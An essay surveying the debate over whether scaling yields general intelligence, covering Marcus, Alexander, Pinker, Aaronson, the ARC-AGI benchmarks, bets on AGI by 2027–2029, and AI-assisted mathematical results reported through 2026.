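GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Lovely lists the headlines, including one in the Financial Times about whether AI was hitting a wall. Yet the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into reasoning training. If so, GPT-5's reception was poor evidence about the effects of scaling up.

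Lovely argues that reports of a wall kept proving wrong because researchers move on to new techniques as old ones level off. Each technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, but overall progress can still be smooth. He compares this to chip-making, where engineers kept replacing methods that had reached their limits. This is a good account of the years since 2022, but it also partly supports Marcus, because it means that progress depends on finding new techniques.

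Sutskever made a similar argument in his November 2025 interview. He accepted that models 100 times larger would be different but did not believe they would transform everything. He also thought that models generalise much worse than people do, and that researchers did not yet know how to fix this.

### How far reinforcement learning can scale

Reinforcement learning gave developers a new way to use more computing power, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in October 2025 that it scales poorly. He cited OpenAI's charts for o1, in which giving the model 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20 to about 80 percent. He estimated that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

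One reason is that a long attempt gives the model very little to learn from. The model may get only a single right-or-wrong mark for thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas when it learns to predict text, it gets feedback on every token.

Reinforcement learning was at first such a small part of training that companies could multiply it many times without spending much more overall. By July 2025, according to the company xAI, its model Grok 4 had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for predicting text. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that level would make training several times more expensive. Ord concluded that this source of improvement was close to running out.

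Ord's calculation relies on a few charts, mostly for one kind of problem, and assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it was. METR's measurements had not shown the slowdown by November 2026, when the length of task that models can complete was still rising fast. Developers may have made reinforcement learning more efficient or found gains elsewhere, and either would be consistent with his argument.

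In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described companies that build practice environments to teach AI models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation would be pointless if AI models were about to learn on the job as people do. This is a strong argument against expecting human-like learning very soon. But a company might still reasonably teach the skills in advance, since a skill learned once is available in every copy of the model.

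### Larger training runs and Gemini 4

Training larger networks on more text also began to produce gains again. Bridgewater, an investment firm, attributes the earlier trouble to difficulties in preparing data and tuning the training process. It says Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was the first model to make effective use of much more of this basic training than GPT-4o received, and that its abilities improved sizeably as a result. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in July 2026 that the basic training of Gemini 4 was under way and was its most ambitious so far.

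Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the new models, scored 53 on a combined index of ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model of that class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 30. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain to fewer false answers and better performance on agentic tasks.

Google's explanation gives scale more weight than most do. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was not yet significantly speeding up AI research as a whole, although it had automated some parts. Decrypt reported that Google credited the model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But a developer can spend computing power on predicting text, on reinforcement learning or on experiments with new methods, and "organisational investment" presumably includes the work of the people running those experiments.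 Google's explanation therefore rules out AI speeding up research as the cause, but does not separate scale from the other possible causes.

### Dividing the credit

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in text prediction to growth in computing power, and the rest to better algorithms. This finding supports the optimists for the period up to GPT-4. The study doesn't cover reasoning models and tools, which came later and mainly improved things other than text prediction.

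The division between scale and better algorithms may be partly artificial. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient over those years. When Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations in small networks and added estimates for others, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the gap came from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with computing power.

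Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new method makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. If a developer adopts the method and enlarges the run at the same time, much of the gain depends on both changes together. People who credit scale and people who credit the new design may therefore be describing the same experiment.

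### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus now says that events have proved him right. The best support for this is the example he gave in June 2022 of an alternative to scale alone, in which a language model is one component of a larger system with symbolic parts. Many leading AI products of 2026 fit that description, though he does not claim that they have reached AGI.

He first made the claim about particular models in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent by itself and 38.6 percent with tools such as a code interpreter. The difference is good evidence that tools help an extensively trained model.

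Marcus's favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where explicit if-then rules decide what happens next. He concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. In a later post, he counts 53 symbolic tools and half a million lines of symbolic code (Marcus, 2026).

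If-then rules are a poor test, however, because nearly all software has them. By that standard, a web browser would count as symbolic AI, and so would the website through which people used GPT-3. Operations that the model can call on for exact results are better evidence, because the model would do the same work less reliably on its own.

The SWE-bench team has compared many models on fixing faults in real programs, using the same simple harness, which is the software around the model. The harness has about 100 lines of code and lets a model do little more than run commands on a computer. GPT-4o, from 2024, fixed about 22 percent of the faults, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fixed about 74 percent. Because the harness was the same, the difference came from the models. Neither model could have changed a file without a computer to run its commands, so the symbolic part was necessary,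 but it does not explain why coding agents improved so much.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Scientific American cites as a good example of a hybrid, is a clearer success for Marcus. A symbolic program deduces facts about a diagram by exact rules, and a language model suggests points or lines to add when the program gets stuck. The symbolic program alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems, and the two together solved 25. But the following year's language models did well at the Olympiad without any such program, so the hybrid was effective but not necessary.

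Marcus has also slightly changed how he describes his 2022 position. Marcus (2026) writes that "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was not about AI's upper limits and that its substance was "100% correct". The article mainly argued for hybrid systems, but it also suggested, far too early, that the field might already be reaching the limits of scaling.

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI are easier to prove right because the term is broad. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". If the field includes any language model that can run a program, hybrids have won, although hardly anyone now defends the opposite view. Marcus himself wants more than this. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rivals, but notes that its designers built it for one purpose.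 He would like a general system that can work out for itself what each task requires, and regards today's hybrids as only a starting point.

Marcus also cites an old opponent, Sam Altman, in support. In early 2026 Altman said he would bet that researchers could find a new architecture as big an advance as the transformer had been. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission of defeat. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that he expects such an architecture to exist and would look for it, not that AGI is impossible without it.

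### Alexander's replies

Alexander has changed his position too, from defending scaling to defending extrapolation. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) looks back on the 2022 debate and argues that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so just above the present level or just below the human level.

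This is a strong reply to anyone who repeatedly predicts that progress will soon stop. It is weaker as evidence about scale, because the systems called "GPT" have used feedback training, tools and reinforcement learning as well as larger networks. A sceptic who said in 2022 that new methods would be necessary could accept every improvement Alexander mentions without changing position.

He made the general argument in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Early that year, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would level off. The next model to appear was well above their curve. Alexander thinks that people who expect a slowdown should either explain what will cause it or admit that they do not understand the process. In the second case they should use Lindy's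 law, a rule of thumb for processes about which nobody knows anything except how long they have lasted. His figures fit this formula, where a is the age of the process and t is the further time:

P(it lasts at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

If the era of scaling began in 2019, it is seven years old. The formula gives it an even chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

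In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he used the same rule to argue that AGI could still be near even if Marcus and LeCun are right that it needs a new paradigm. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of something that important within about five years. Companies could then apply enormous computing power to the new method immediately, whereas developers spent much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT building up to that scale. He also thinks that new paradigms mostly allow scaling to continue once an old method stops producing gains, so progress might resume from the point where language models had stalled.

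This is Alexander's best answer to Marcus, because he accepts Marcus's premise but denies that it offers much reassurance about timing. The exact numbers deserve less weight because they depend on which events count as paradigms, and he and Marcus could not agree on that in 2022. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, and counting from then would give an even chance of another advance within two years.

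He also assumes that the next great advance would supply whatever AGI still lacks. LeCun said in 2022 that nobody knew how many concepts were missing. If several are missing, a 25 percent chance of finding one within three years is little help in predicting when researchers will find the last.

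## What would count as general intelligence

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is of little use without a way to tell whether it has. Alexander relied on what most people would accept as AGI. Steven Pinker, who joined the debate in June 2022 with an essay on Aaronson's blog, thought "general intelligence" was a meaningless idea. Others tried to define it by describing tests, and AI models have since done well on some of these.

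### Pinker's objection

Pinker separated the scientific question of how people think from the engineering question of how to build better AI. On the scientific question, he gave several kinds of evidence that people do not learn language as GPT-3 did. He wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk fairly well after three years. Children also need people and surroundings to make sense of what they hear. The hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television, but GPT-3 learned from text alone. Baby talk is also nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT.

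GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so half a trillion words is probably too high, but the comparison with a child hardly depends on the exact figure. A child who heard speech in every waking minute would have heard less than two years of it by the age of three. The comparison is good evidence about people but only weak evidence about what a larger GPT could do. Pinker accepted this, noting that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

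Steven Pinker objected that definitions of AGI were either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or described a magical power to solve any problem. He accepted the "general intelligence" of IQ research, a statistical measure of how far people's scores on different tests rise and fall together, but he compared it to horsepower, which is meaningful but does not explain how a car moves.

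Pinker proposed defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. It can also work under professional rules and fail under college rules. Goals have to come from outside the system, and no physical system can know everything about its environment. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that AI would bring only "better and better gadgets".

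This conclusion does not follow from the definition, because many goals can share one mechanism. For example, a good college player who turns professional soon adjusts to the new rules, and the ability to adjust is useful under both sets. Pinker is right that no system could do well at every conceivable goal, but most people who talk about AGI have in mind only the range of goals that humans pursue.

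Pinker's forecast about gadgets was partly right. Waymo's cars and AlphaFold 2 are specialised machines of the kind he expected. But GPT-6 Astra, which won NetHack, is also a general assistant that writes software and fills in forms. Pinker asked who would care whether the best self-driving car was also a good babysitter, but AI companies valued breadth highly and built their most capable products around single models that handle many kinds of work.

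### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead, he gave the example of a machine that would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added simulations of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all just as fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves.

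A superintelligent machine could in principle work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, if thinking is a kind of computation. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AGI this way, but he used the example to show that something would plainly count as superintelligence, leaving only the engineering question. He conceded that progress so far might have covered almost none of the distance to that goal.

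Pinker replied that Einstein's genius did not extend to many areas. Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he believed that only a world government could save humanity. Pinker argued that a machine that produced such advice in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent.

He also doubted that speed would help science much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol doubles the number of theories to check, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten symbols longer, because 2^10 is 1,024. But Einstein never searched blindly, and Aaronson rightly answered that he had assumed a machine with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and then sped it up.

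Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Accelerator experiments and clinical trials take just as long however fast scientists think, and scientists need the results to decide which theories are worth exploring. General relativity predicts how far the sun bends starlight, but astronomers needed a solar eclipse to test the prediction, and first confirmed it during the eclipse of 1919. An Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would therefore speed up physics by much less than a thousand times.

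The thought experiment refutes the claim that nothing could count as a more general or more powerful intelligence than ours. It gives little help in judging existing systems, which surpass most experts at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do. Judging those systems requires either a measure of intelligence or a list of tasks.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, had proposed a measure in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because a developer can buy it, either with more training examples or by building in knowledge. What matters is how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills. Much simplified, for tasks that a system learns to a given level, his formula is

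intelligence = average of [difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty here means how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. By this measure, the enormous amount of text GPT-3 needed for training counts against its intelligence, whereas Pinker took it as evidence only about people.

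Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, are meant to require as little prior knowledge as possible. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. Solvers need no language or facts, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest that Chollet co-founded.

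In the first contest, in 2020, the best program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, while GPT-3 solved none. Scores were still low in 2022, which supported the sceptics at the time. Reasoning models later raised them, and OpenAI's o3 passed 75 percent in December 2024.

ARC-AGI-2 followed with harder puzzles. Of the two to ten members of the public who tried each puzzle, at least two solved it, but this does not mean that any one person could solve them all. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24 percent. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later four teams passed 85 percent and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent.

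Contest programs run offline on modest hardware, so these gains did not come from renting a larger model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard with an open-source language model, compressed to fit on four graphics chips. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another checked and revised their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. A network with 76 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, reached 36 percent after training from scratch. Size helps with these puzzles, but it is clearly not the only way to get better at them.

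ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with unfamiliar games in March 2026. The player receives only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a actions, its score for that level is

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

According to The Decoder, an AI that uses ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 percent. This scoring penalises blind trial and error and brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

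The best models scored under 1 percent at the launch. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest verified score, 7.8 percent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent followed in September, and it reached 99.9 percent with different software around it. The later results that Faisal gives show the same gap:

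| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. This difference explains only part of Astra's higher score, which Constantin (2026) attributed to the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes that tripled Sol's score in July, but three times 7.8 percent is still less than a quarter of Astra's score. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago when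 they play a game, while the standard one is better for comparing companies.

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. It did so by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had devised. Zeng and colleagues had earlier scored 99 percent on the public games with Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it. However, they reran the games with low scores and kept the better result.

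ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ganglani's *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (2026) reports that ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet nevertheless said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward.

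ARC Prize has good reason to be cautious. The score depends on the actions a model takes inside a game and leaves out everything the model learned before. Chollet's formula divides by all of that experience, so a model could beat people at ARC-AGI-3 and still be far less intelligent than they are by his measure. One can reply that people also start with a long evolutionary history, and that nobody knows how to measure that history in the same units as a model's training data.

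The planned successor, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether AI can invent new ideas, which Faisal says its designers still see as a gap in AI's abilities. Earlier versions were persuasive because ordinary people found them easy. If the next test requires real originality, many people may fail it too, so a low score would no longer show that AI lacks an ability most people have.

### The offer to Elon Musk

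At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quoted the tweet and Gary Marcus's reply, an open letter offering to bet Musk $100,000.

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus described AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped introduce the term, said he was happy with that description. The description was still too vague for a bet, so Marcus added five tasks that he and Ernest Davis had worked out. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. In 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three.

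| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives | Untested on the bet's terms |
| Read a novel and reliably answer such questions, going beyond the literal text | Untested on the bet's terms |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Partly done at most |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Partly done |
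| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Partly done |

Marcus arranged the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need expertise. For machines, cooking now looks like the hardest.

Current models could probably pass the novel test. They can take in a whole book, and their results on unfamiliar games and new mathematics make it unlikely that they would need other people's summaries to understand it. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that LaMDA could already discuss *Les Misérables*, but that a fair test needed a new novel that nobody had written about. The film test also requires a system to connect pictures, speech and silences over two hours. No judges have ruled on either task, and doing either "reliably" could be the hard part, since models still sometimes invent facts.

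Robots have made real but limited progress towards kitchen work. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot putting away dishes and wiping up spills in homes that were not in its training data. Meta's V-JEPA 2, tested the same year, needed photographs of the intermediate stages to pick up a cup and put it down. A cook also has to handle knives, heat and slippery food, and notice when something is burning. Marcus told The Next Web that he did not expect truly general-purpose humanoid robots this decade, and so far that looks reasonable.

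The coding task is odd because few people could do it if it were taken literally. If a programmer makes an average of one mistake in every 10,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent, a program of that length has about a 37 percent chance of having no bugs. AI agents now write working software on this scale, as the 2,783 programs in the Minecraft experiment show, but those agents spent much of their time on repairs. Developers would count that as success, but a strict judge of the bet might not.

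The mathematical proof task is difficult because it covers "arbitrary" proofs. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. reported that its AI agent Gauss, with guidance from mathematicians, had taken three weeks to convert a long and difficult proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem into code that a computer can check. But many published proofs depend on chains of earlier papers that nobody has converted, so a system might have to convert a whole field before it could start on one result.

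If models can handle films and novels, Musk would need only one more task to win, and the code and proof tasks are both plausible. Forecasters on the website Metaculus already favoured his side in June 2022. By January 2025, the site's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve at least three of the five tasks before 2030.

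Musk never accepted Marcus's bet. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, others joined, and the pool reached $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his forecasts were hunches. We can infer little about AI from his silence, because he may well have turned down a bet he was likely to win. Half a million dollars meant almost nothing to him, and he had no need to commit himself to somebody else's definition.

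In August 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared this with Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no answer.

### What AI has proved

In June 2022, Aaronson wrote that by the end of the decade people would find out whether language models could represent the outside world and themselves, reject absurd premises and avoid contradicting themselves. They might even learn whether the models could produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses. Proofs were among the more ambitious abilities he listed, but AI produced original ones well before 2030.

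In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this maximum to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a point's coordinates into new ones. It states that if such a map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly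 unlikely to be found by brute force. This bears on Pinker's argument about speed, because a faster blind search would probably have missed it.

In the same month, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture is that every graph without bridges has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice.

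The October result was in computer science and concerned the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best known methods took time that grew roughly as the square of the list's length, and many other results relied on the assumption that no method could do much better. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted this assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The result's importance is theoretical, since the new exponent by itself would save less than 2 percent of the time for a list of a billion numbers.

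The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had considered it perhaps the most important open problem in their subject.

Progress on Aaronson's other items has been less even. Othello-GPT and Astra's written rules are good evidence that networks can represent at least a small world. Models are much better at rejecting absurd premises than GPT-3 was when Davis asked about the dead cow, but they still produce confident-sounding falsehoods.

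Pinker could answer that mathematics is one environment with one kind of goal, and that a machine for proving theorems is a very good gadget. That answer is partly persuasive, because proofs can be checked, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for reinforcement learning. But Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are general assistants that also write software and answer questions about cooking. The same network that helps to prove a theorem can explain it to a schoolchild, which one would not expect from a gadget in Pinker's sense.

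People still chose most of the famous problems, which earlier mathematicians had already stated precisely. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think AI has shown it can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. That doesn't show that it can find a question as fruitful as Riemann's, though very few people could do that either.

### The bet on the end of 2027

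In December 2024, Marcus found a willing opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, and the money will go to charity. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent. Marcus and Brundage write in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and should not suggest that Marcus lacks confidence.

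Four of the tasks come from the offer to Musk: films, novels, code and proofs. The others are:

- write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventions
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
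- make scientific discoveries that change a field and deserve a Nobel Prize

The tasks exclude physical work so that the result does not depend on robots. A system may need some tailoring for different tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Each attempt should use no more than about a million dollars of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel acceptable to both sides will decide the result, with wide discretion. The proof task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas into checkable form, and the papers must rely mainly on results that are already in that form.

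Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three prizes even if AI does everything else. Almost no humans meet that requirement, and one reader commented that such work would show much more than AGI. Both men agree that a win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Because the requirement is so hard to meet, a win for Marcus would be only weak evidence that it had not. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance in January 2025.

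Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He may be applying the terms strictly. Astra's results on unfamiliar games come close to the video-game task, though ARC-AGI-3's games are much smaller than commercial ones and the Minecraft agents took 27 hours to win. The Riemann proof deserves the highest honours in its field, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether the proof counts as a scientific discovery. Alpöge's part in it might also be more than the "little or no human involvement" that the bet allows.

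### Whether AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". When pressed, he was less definite, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). AGI was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so the company could use the word without legal consequences. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

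OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is about work, puzzle games are poor evidence that a system meets it. OpenAI has its own test of professional tasks, GDPval, but the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that it gave no GDPval result for Astra. Astra's successor fell short of an employee's standard when Epoch AI tried it on Epoch AI's own work.

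The best argument that AGI has arrived is the breadth of what one system can do. It can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, write long programs and work on problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. We would call a person who could do all that generally intelligent, even if they could not cook and sometimes made things up. People are also unreliable and specialised, so a standard that excluded anything with a weakness would exclude every human.

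Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares Astra to the first smartphone, which lacked most of what phones do today but began the smartphone era. People may look back on Astra in the same way. He calls Astra "proto-AGI" because it has not shown human-level ability across real life, open-ended invention or superiority at most valuable work. The comparison explains what Brockman might mean, but it can be checked only in hindsight.

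The best argument on the other side is that the models' weaknesses are unlike those of any healthy adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group that included Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divided intellect into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a theory from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Almost anyone can learn from their mistakes in the first month of a job and do better in the second.

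Files of notes make up for some of this, as the NetHack and ARC results show, and most people would say that a person with severe memory loss still has general intelligence. Even so, an employer would notice the difference every day. Marcus also expects Astra to do best on tasks where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Broad scores do not settle whether a model has general intelligence, because they are averages that depend on which tests are included. Pixel Magazine reported that Epoch AI's index of more than 50 tests put Astra clearly ahead of 267 other models, while Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Pinker's view explains this well, since ranking general ability requires deciding how much each goal matters. The idea of general ability can still be meaningful, just as we can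 call someone a good athlete while disagreeing about how to weigh speed and stamina.

Forecasts also depend on the definition. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report does not define AGI. The report grades its own forecasts every year, and it is hard to see how anyone could grade this one. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for systems that outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and most of the year's mathematical results.
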